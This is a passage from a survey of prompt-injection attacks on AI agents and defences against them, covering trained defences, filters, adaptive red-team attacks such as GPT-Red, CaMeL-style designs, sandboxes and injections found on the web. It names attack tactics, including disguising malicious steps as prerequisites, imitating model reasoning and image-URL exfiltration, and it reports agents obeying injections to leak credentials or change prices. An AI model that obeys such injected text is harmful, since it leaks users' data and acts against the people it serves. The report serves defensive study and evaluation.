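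Training is meant to build the same priorities into the weights. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. OpenAI trains its models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict.

StruQ, an academic defence, puts untrusted data in a separate message type and trains the model to ignore instructions there. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SecPO* that SecAlign and its successor, Meta-SecAlign, train on pairs of answers. The trainers take a request and a document with a second instruction planted in it, and produce one answer to the request and another to the planted instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

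A filter is usually a small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks. It checks text before the model reads it, or the model's output afterwards. Other filters, such as MELON, check the agent's actions. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON treats the tool results as hostile.

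### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the researchers argue that those papers used fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones, so the team tried adaptive attacks tuned to each defence. They presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, an academic conference.

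Each attack was a loop of proposing some text, scoring how close it came to working, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Four kinds of attacker ran the loop:

- A gradient method used the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. It was unreliable, and the researchers used it against only one defence.
- A reinforcement learning method trained an attacking model, with a higher reward for attempts that came closer.
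- A search method had a language model rewrite promising attempts from a varied pool.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the best automated result against each defence.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt wording | Over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Prompt wording chosen by an optimiser | 98% |
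| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model repeating a secret word | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

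AgentDojo's ready-made attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching. The adaptive search raised the rate to over 95% against both defenses. One successful attack on sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request is little help against this, because the attacker claims to be serving that request.

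Contest participants beat all 40 challenges, and their successful attacks included 265 on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios and the participants in 100%. The 100% is a collective result, so it doesn't mean a typical participant could beat every defence.

The jump from 1% to 95% also overstates how much cleverer the adaptive attacks were, because the attacker got many more attempts. A fairer comparison is with an undefended model facing the same search. Chen and colleagues made this comparison on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, allowing up to 800 attempts at each of 80 tasks. The search succeeded on 65 tasks (81.3%) without defensive training and 63 (78.8%) with Meta-SecAlign's training. The same training had looked very effective against ready-made attacks, cutting their success rate from 26.9% to 2.2%.

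### Does the test ask too much?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested each defence in isolation. They also gave the search each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often couldn't see. They wanted to find out whether a defence could fail and deliberately ignored how much effort that took. This is normal in security research, but a company also needs to know the effort required, because most attackers will give up or choose an easier target if an attack is too hard.

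Products also change over time, unlike the defences described in published papers. Google says it continually retrains its classifiers and updates its other protections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses automated attackers to find weaknesses in its browser agent so it can fix them before criminals exploit them.

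Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *AutoPI* that a leading model trained to resist injection is already better protected than the models in most academic tests. None of the four adaptive attackers they tried succeeded in more than 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5. Nasr and colleagues used different attackers and budgets, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is large.

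Other trained models are also much more vulnerable when an attacker can keep revising an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave an attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 browsing tasks. The original injections worked on 0.49% of tasks with GPT-5.5 and 2.05% with Claude Sonnet 5. Once the attacker could revise them, those figures rose to 65.23% and 30.66%. Most of the successes only changed the agent's answer. When the attacker had to change something in an application, the rates were 28.52% and 7.90%.

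Attackers also do better against a newer model when they can query it more. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the maximum query budget. Developers can therefore fairly say that Nasr and colleagues' results don't describe their current products, but continual training has so far made attacks harder without ruling them out. Adding more filters may not stop the remaining attacks either, since Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several.

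### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a model it doesn't release, to attack other models. GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve against each other. In a typical exercise for indirect injection, a defending agent works on a task and GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

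OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a rebuilt version of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, while people did so in 13%. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, then persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the rebuilt Arena, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

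Wallace and colleagues also kept some scenarios and types of successful attack out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to new attacks, but nearly half still worked in the worst case.

Most of these figures come from tests in which OpenAI supplied both the attacker and the defender. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol did barely better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train GPT-5.5, so this comparison doesn't measure the whole benefit of training with GPT-Red. But it suggests some of the latest gains are specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces.

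### When more attacks make worse training data

Training a model on more successful attacks does not always make it safer, according to a November 2026 experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The researchers ran two published attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

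| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked after training, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers think this happened because an attack tool tends to reuse whatever works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. The model then trains on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks and remains vulnerable to others.

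A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model on them. The experiment compares two trained copies, so it doesn't show that either did worse than the untrained model.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found that successful attacks don't automatically make useful training data. According to Damianakis and Psounis, adding attacks built from only two templates to the study's training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also cite Anthropic, which trained a model to recognise injections in tool results and found that early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted.

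It is hard to train an attack tool to produce varied attacks. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attacking models learn to satisfy a diversity measure without becoming more diverse. Zorz says that RL-Hammer did this by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, the attacker settled on a narrow set of strategies. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to look for more.

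Damianakis and Psounis instead give the attacker a list of 34 techniques. With 529 attempts per scenario, their tool broke 67.0% of AgentDojo scenarios on one model when it kept improving a good starting attack, using 20 techniques. Working through the whole list lowered the success rate to 42.9% but succeeded with 31 techniques. The second set of attacks might make better training data despite its lower success rate, but the researchers haven't yet trained a model on it.

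### Training the attacker and defender together

Another approach is to keep searching for new attacks as the defender learns, so that the training data targets its remaining weaknesses. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) first showed why a fixed set of attacks isn't enough. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks, keeping the same goals but making the harmful action look like part of the normal work and happen several steps later. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign and from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard.

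In each round of CODEL, an automated search looks for injections that still work against the current defender, preferring those that take longest to change its behaviour. The defender then trains on these injections, which stops some of them from working, and the search begins again.

The scoring discourages the defender from giving up on the user's task. The defender earns 2 points for refusing the attack and 1.2 for making progress, but loses 8 for obeying the attack and 2.5 for wasting a step. Refusing the attack while making progress therefore earns 3.2 points, while refusing it and wasting the step loses half a point.

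In tests on three benchmarks, this reduced the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. The trained agents completed 83.1% of the users' tasks while under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best rival defence. These are good results, but Yang and colleagues themselves describe the attacks in mainstream benchmarks as static and explicit, so the results are weaker evidence of protection against a persistent attacker.

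Chen and colleagues' method, SecPO, has undergone a harder test. They identified two reasons why Meta-SecAlign failed, one being that it was trained only on simple, fixed attacks. SecPO instead has an AI attacker try up to 240 injections on the model for each training example and keeps the strongest.

The other reason was a penalty meant to preserve the model's usefulness. Meta-SecAlign penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour on the same input. When the input contains an injection, the original behaviour is often to obey it, so the penalty pulls the model back towards the mistake. SecPO changes the comparison to a model that behaves as if the injection weren't there:

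P_ideal(answer | request and injected document) = P_original(answer | request and clean document)

The trainers can calculate the right-hand side because they made the injected document from a clean one. The 800-attempt search broke 78.8% of tasks with Meta-SecAlign but 8.8%, or 7 out of 80, with SecPO. To train the tested model with SecPO, Chen and colleagues reused attacks they had generated while training a smaller one, which suggests that developers can share the attacks, the expensive part of the work. In the test, the software correctly labels untrusted text, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who gets a message into a trusted channel.

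### False alarms, delay and lost usefulness

A filter that wrongly flags harmless text can make an agent unusable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran detectors on ordinary tool results from AgentDojo. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of them and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. The second figure is higher because a task usually involves several tool results, and one false alarm is enough to stop it. With three results per task, and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

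1 − 0.699³ ≈ 66%

PIGuard, the filter that did best against Nasr and colleagues' automated search, would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. The two Prompt Guard 2 models were far less disruptive, flagging 0.6% and 0.0% of results. But a company could easily choose badly if it judged a detector by its performance on ordinary text. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of emails and 0.5% of web pages, and those rates did not predict how it would treat the output of an agent's tools.

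Retraining a filter on new attacks can increase false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on hostile pop-ups that had compromised two web agents about 90% of the time. Afterwards none of the attacks worked, but the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

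Filters that call a large model can also be slow. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a set of checks on text from security logs. The checks raised the share of attacks caught from 25.0% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines, but the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. An agent that screened 20 documents one after another would take more than four extra minutes. Small classifiers are much faster. In *BELLS-O* (2026), one called PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds on most datasets and 1.1 seconds on a dataset with long prompts.

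Some defences that control the agent's steps or tool calls also prevent it from finishing legitimate work. Damianakis and Psounis tested three such defences against injections that had previously succeeded, without adapting the attacks to the defences. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the injections still worked, but all three defences reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, by 18 to 32 percentage points.

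Training can interfere with normal use much less than filters do. Chen and colleagues' model averaged 88.9% on six general benchmarks before SecPO and 89.1% after. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks did not affect the model's normal capabilities. But this training requires access to the weights, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the developer's training and accept the drawbacks of any filters the company adds itself.

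## Can system design contain a hijacked agent?

System design can stop a hijacked agent from doing many kinds of harm, but it usually also prevents some useful work. Training and filters lower the chance that an injection succeeds, while the designs in this section limit what the agent can do after one has succeeded. At Black Hat in 2025, Lynch and Harang advised developers to assume that attackers may control the model and to choose the agent's tools accordingly.

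### Least privilege

Least privilege is the old security rule that a person or program should have only the access that the job requires. It is harder to apply to an agent, because the job changes with every request. The office assistant needs file search when the employee asks about a contract, but not when the employee asks for a summary of the morning's email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions anyone has authorised.

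NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the weaknesses that the company's red team kept finding during six months of attacking agents inside organisations. Some agents held one person's credentials but accepted instructions from anyone on the internal network. Many could run any code through their tools and connect to any outside address. Passwords and keys were often in plain text where the agent could read them.

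The team recommends giving an agent no more access than the person using it has, blocking all outgoing connections except those on a short approved list, and issuing credentials that expire when the task ends. It wants ordinary software to enforce these limits, because its testers routinely got models to break rules written in a prompt. Where a company had restricted outgoing connections, the testers had to work entirely through conversation with the agent, which made their attacks slower and less reliable. They still got some credentials out through the chat window, so a company that blocks the network still needs to keep secrets away from the agent.

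### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a quick test of a design. Until models can reliably resist injection, an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

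The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C includes changing things, so the rule also covers an injection that deletes files. Meta shows how a designer could remove each property from an agent that manages email, and gives other examples.

| Property removed | In the email agent | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent with access to live systems, which reads only material by approved authors |
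| B | It works in a test environment with no real data | A research agent that browses the web from a sandbox with no saved logins |
| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | A travel agent that asks before it books or pays |

An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

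The rule is easy to apply but coarse. Removing property A works only if the trusted sources deserve trust, and an attacker may have taken over a colleague's account. Meta also notes that an agent that passes the test can still give false answers, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. An assistant for a sales team needs all three properties, so the rule requires a person or some other reliable check to supervise it.

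### Autonomy levels and tainted data

A designer can more easily keep untrusted text away from a dangerous tool when the agent is predictable. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* matches controls to the autonomy levels that Lynch and Harang presented at Black Hat.

| Level | What the system does | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calls one model once | Ordinary security for online services |
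| 1 | Makes a fixed chain of calls | Order the steps so that untrusted text never reaches a sensitive tool |
| 2 | Branches at fixed points | List every path and isolate or clean the risky ones |
| 3 | Loops, and revises its own plan | Clean incoming text and trace where it goes |

A higher level isn't necessarily more dangerous. A level 3 agent with no sensitive tools may do little harm beyond producing misinformation, while a level 1 system can do great damage if a stranger's text goes straight into a payment tool.

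Taint tracing follows untrusted text through an agent's run. Once such text enters, the software marks the run as tainted and then blocks sensitive tools or asks the user before each use. When the agent works in a loop, the taint soon spreads to everything. After reading one outside email, the office assistant would need permission for almost every later action. NVIDIA treats approval of every sensitive call as a last resort, for cases where the text can be neither cleaned nor traced.

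### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, traces individual values instead of whole runs. It extends a 2023 proposal by Willison for two models, one that has tools and never sees untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

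1. The planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the last email, get Bob's address from it, send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source.
3. The reading model extracts the address. It can't call tools, and it must return something in the form of an email address.
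4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the user has to approve it.

The records attached to each value are called capabilities. They can also state who may read the value.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of attack that this design addresses. In a control-flow attack, the injected text changes which actions the agent takes. A separate planner prevents this because it finishes the program without seeing the email. In a data-flow attack, the actions stay the same but the attacker changes a value, such as the recipient. Willison's original proposal was vulnerable to this because an injection could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. CaMeL's last two steps are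 meant to catch such changes.

### Results on AgentDojo

Several groups have since run CaMeL on AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.3% of the time with CaMeL. Attacks from an automated generator succeeded 34.7% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with CaMeL. But CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 63.2% to 28.1%.

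*SecureClaw* (2026) reported similar results. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. A rival design that keeps the usual loop of tool calls completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded. These results don't match the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL maintains comparable task performance.

Some of the loss may come from how testers set CaMeL up. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to reach reasonable performance, and argues that writing them is a modest, one-time job. A company could write them for its own tools, but it would also need them for every other tool its employees connect.

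CaMeL also uses more computation. In *CapLite* (2026), a test on small models, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 for an undefended agent, and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. The paper's own, simpler design let through none and completed as many tasks with 17,100 tokens per task. Three looser defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack but let through 214 to 676 attacks.

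Separating the planner from the reader isn't enough without policy checks. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with the checks turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent became far less useful. The policies also have to be written and kept up to date, which CaMeL's designers acknowledge is a burden.

### What the guarantee covers

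Suppose the user's request is honest, the interpreter works correctly and the policies are right. CaMeL then guarantees two things:

- Text from an untrusted source can't add a tool call that the planner's program doesn't contain.
- A value that came from an untrusted source can't reach a tool where the policy forbids it.

Despite both points, an injection can still make the reading model write a false summary, which the employee may believe. Dehghantanha lists two other gaps: data can leak through side channels, and several permitted transfers can combine into one that nobody would have permitted. The second gap is hard to close because, as *CaMeLoT* explains, CaMeL checks each tool call separately and has no rules about sequences of calls.

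The guarantee also weakens when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. In the rerun without policy checks, the planner wrote a loop that would carry out whatever the file requested, with a branch for each tool, so an attacker who could edit the file could choose the actions. CaMeL's original evaluation recorded only two successful injections. One was a payment of this kind, which the designers had excluded from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

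### The mailbox assistant under CaMeL

Suppose the mailbox assistant runs on CaMeL, and the employee asks for a summary of Harlow's messages, including the one with the hidden instruction to leak the contract budget. The planner's program finds the messages, passes them to the reading model and displays the summary. Even if the reading model is completely fooled and writes "now search for the budget" in its answer, no software acts on that sentence. The program contains no file search or web request, so the budget isn't leaked.

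Data can still leak through the display unless the designer anticipates it. If the screen loads images, the reading model could put text from the emails into an image's address, and loading the image would send that text to the server at that address. The budget is safe because the reading model never had it, but the emails could leak, so the display needs a policy just as the tools do.

Next the employee asks the assistant to open the price list that Harlow linked to and compare it with the budget. The request is sensible, but the web address comes from an email, so a strict policy blocks the request or asks the employee to approve an address they may not recognize. A request to do whatever Harlow needs for the renewal is even harder to handle, because the steps are in the email and the planner can't write them in advance. The employee would have to read the email and ask for each step separately,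 which is most of the work the assistant was supposed to save.

### Rules by origin and rules in the operating system

Newer designs try to keep the control over data while letting the agent choose its own steps. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets rules only for the sensitive details of an action, such as who receives a payment. Before work starts, a model given only trusted information selects which sources may supply each detail. A source can be the user's request, a sender whose identity the platform has verified, or a protected record such as the order history. The agent then works in its usual loop, but when it tries to change something or send data out, ordinary code checks that each sensitive value appears in an accepted source.

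Such a rule could also stop some false information. If the refund amount in the earlier dispute had to come from the order record, the check would reject the buyer's inflated figure, however plausible the message was.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) omits the planning step. Tools usually return an email's sender or a payment's account number in a labelled field, while an injection normally arrives in free text. SPILLWAY allows an action if the user named the recipient or a tool returned the recipient in a labelled field. It refuses most other actions, although a second model may reconsider some refusals.

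*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a defense that works at a lower level. It attaches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every attempt to open a file, start a program or make a connection. Argus compares these operations with the user's request, stops any process that conflicts with it and lets the agent try another way.

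| System | Attacks | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| ROPE (AgentDyn benchmark, GPT-4o-mini) | 0.3% succeeded, against 49.6% with no defence | 36.7% of tasks completed, against 46.7% with no defence |
| SPILLWAY (AgentDojo, three models) | None succeeded with the standard attack; 0.6% with a trained attacker | Under half a second of delay per task |
| Argus (its own benchmark, four models) | 74.1% blocked on average, from 61.1% to 100% by model | 96.8% to 98.4% of usefulness kept |

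The rows come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the systems. One of SPILLWAY's text-cleaning rules matches the template that the standard attack uses, which makes its zero less impressive. The trained attacker's injections also weren't tuned to SPILLWAY. Ma and colleagues let an attacker optimise against their running defence, and it made little difference.

Argus lets through about a quarter of attacks, but a company can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. It can also deal with actions that an origin check handles badly. For example, when a coding agent runs a project's tests, there is no recipient or account number to check, and the danger is in what the tests do when they run.

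All three depend on something outside the model. ROPE needs verified identities, so an attacker who has taken over Harlow's real account would pass. Ma and colleagues also assume that no tool is malicious. Lim and colleagues exclude from their scope harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient, such as a false invoice forwarded to the finance team.

### Layered sandboxes

Sandboxes restrict an agent's environment rather than its plan. After the credential leak through a GitHub issue, Roblox built a sandbox with several layers. *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) lists four of them. The last column below is an inference about how each could affect a similar leak.

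| Layer | What it does | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| File-system virtualisation | Shows the agent a limited set of files | The agent can't find credentials stored elsewhere on the machine |
| Credential isolation | Keeps secrets out of the agent's environment | The agent has nothing to upload |
| Network policy | Limits where the agent can connect | The upload fails, unless the policy allows that use of GitHub |
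| Behavioural monitoring | Watches for unusual actions | Staff may notice an upload that got through |

*Day 2 Briefings* (Hayes, 2026) adds a gateway that all prompts and tool calls pass through, and network profiles that cut the agent off from live systems.

Credential isolation is probably the most valuable layer against this leak, because it works whatever the agent does. The network layer is weaker because it has to allow GitHub, which developers need for their work. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a hostile file that contained instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the connection because it went to Anthropic, which the product has to reach. Anthropic now checks whose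 key a request carries as well as its destination.

A talk listed by the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec (2026) describes another way to inspect approved connections, using a sandbox for coding agents that decrypts outgoing web traffic and examines its contents. Conference Intel's *Release the Kraken* (2026) identifies the speaker, Sakina Mithani, as a Roblox engineer.

Layers of defense can also interfere with one another. Anthropic's agent Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This contained the agent well but also kept out companies' monitoring software. To make up for this, Anthropic offers activity logs, but administrators can read them only afterwards. Roblox promised that its Black Hat talk would cover three problems that sandboxing alone can't solve.

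A sandbox does help when the model has no reason to be suspicious. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a hostile prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training a model to prefer the user's instructions was no help, because the user had supplied this one. Blocking the outside connection or the agent's access to the folder holding the credentials would have helped.

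### Do people read what they approve?

Many of these designs fall back on asking the user for approval. Claude Code originally did this before every file change, command and network connection, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. Users also paid less attention as requests accumulated.

Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate doesn't prove on its own that users are careless. A better measure would be how often they approve a harmful request. But the high approval rate does explain why their attention lapses. If one request in a thousand is hostile, a user who approves everything without reading will be right 99.9% of the time. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message when jet-lagged.

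Asking users for permission less often may help. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude Code work freely inside the project folder, with no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. That may be a better use of their attention, but it depends on their noticing trouble in time.

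The approval request also has to include the information a person needs to judge it. Developers can usually read a command, but Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to, so Cowork relies on fixed limits instead. A system that tracks where data came from could warn that an email's recipient address came from a stranger's message, which is more useful than just asking whether to send the email. Approval is most useful for rare actions with serious consequences, when the screen shows exactly what will happen.

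### The cost to open-ended tasks

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents for tasks whose steps nobody knows in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 collection of secure designs, concedes that its patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many users would turn off a protection that cut an assistant's task completion rate from 63% to 28%, even if it made the assistant secure.

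Part of this loss comes from early engineering. On a benchmark where many tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way, ROPE reduced the share of tasks completed by 10 percentage points, while Progent, an older defence, reduced it by 40. Computation is also unlikely to be the obstacle. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop, where the screen changes after every click. On 17 tasks, the agent's output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000, but even with the most expensive extra checks, commercial model fees totalled $18.37, or about a dollar a task.

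Containing an agent will still limit what it can do for its user. When an employee tells an assistant to do whatever an email requests, the email's author chooses the actions, and a record of where the text came from can't show whether that author means well. A designer can check the author's identity, limit the assistant's actions or have it ask the employee, but each of these takes away some of the freedom the employee wanted to give the assistant.

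That freedom is much less dangerous when the agent has little to leak or damage. A coding agent can try anything in a disposable sandbox with no credentials or network, and a research agent can browse the web freely without access to anyone's files. An assistant is harder to contain if one task requires it to use a person's private data, read strangers' messages and take actions. Meta expects some of the most popular uses to be of this kind, including agents that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

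## Are criminals attacking AI systems in practice?

Criminals are attacking AI systems, but the clearest cases involve hijacked servers and stolen account keys. There is less evidence that they succeed with prompt injection. Thousands of web pages contain text meant to redirect AI systems, yet none of the four main studies of such text in 2026 identified a victim.

### Four levels of evidence

Security companies use the phrase "in the wild" for findings of very different strength, so it helps to ask which of four things a company has established.

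| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration | The attack can work on a real product | EchoLeak, which researchers used against Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Hostile text found online | Somebody has put an injection where an agent might read it | A web page with hidden steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal |
| An attempt against a real agent | Somebody has aimed an injection at an agent that does real work | The injection attempts Microsoft saw in public code repositories that run agents |
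| A confirmed loss | An agent obeyed, and somebody lost data, money or control | The Roblox credentials that Claude Code uploaded |

A "detection" usually means only that a scanner found hostile text, not that an agent read or obeyed it.

Most evidence of real attempts and losses concerns coding agents. Examples include the Roblox leak and the attacks on GitHub workflows that RyotaK mentioned. Freysa, the agent that gave away about $47,000 in 2024, is a poor example of crime because it was a public game whose players paid for a chance to win the money.

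### Injected text on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed of the four studies. Two of the researchers work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Google ran a similar search. The other two studies came from security companies. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, produced one, and Forcepoint produced the other, which appears in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*.

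| Study | Where the researchers looked | What they found | Did any AI system obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, plus two search engines for internet-connected machines | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | Models obeyed in 1.6% of runs in a summarising test; no live agents tested |
| Google | Several monthly Common Crawl archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | A 32% rise in malicious cases from November 2025 to February 2026; no total given | Not tested |
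| Unit 42 | Data from the company's own monitoring | Twelve numbered cases and a scam advertisement; no total given | No known success against a working ad checker |
| Sewani | Data from Forcepoint's own monitoring | Ten pages | None shown |

Injections are hard to count because tutorials and news articles quote the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then reviewed the matches, many of them in groups. In Common Crawl, fewer than half of the 27,860 matches were real injections. They were on 9,676 pages:

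9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.0008%

That is about one page in 124,000. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images.

The researchers also sorted the injections from all three sources by purpose. Some injections count in more than one row.

| What the text tried to do | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
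| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal secrets or a system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like self-defence. Of the 2,042 websites in the whole collection, at least 1,617 (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042) had both disruptive text and text protecting their content. The sites' own operators had written 78% of the injections, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. An operator who tells visiting AI systems to output random numbers probably wants to drive scrapers away, not to harm anyone.

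The number of injections is also a poor guide to the number of people writing them, because 54 templates account for 95% of the collection. One template, which tells the AI system to send its user to a particular website, appears 1,262 times, all on a single site.

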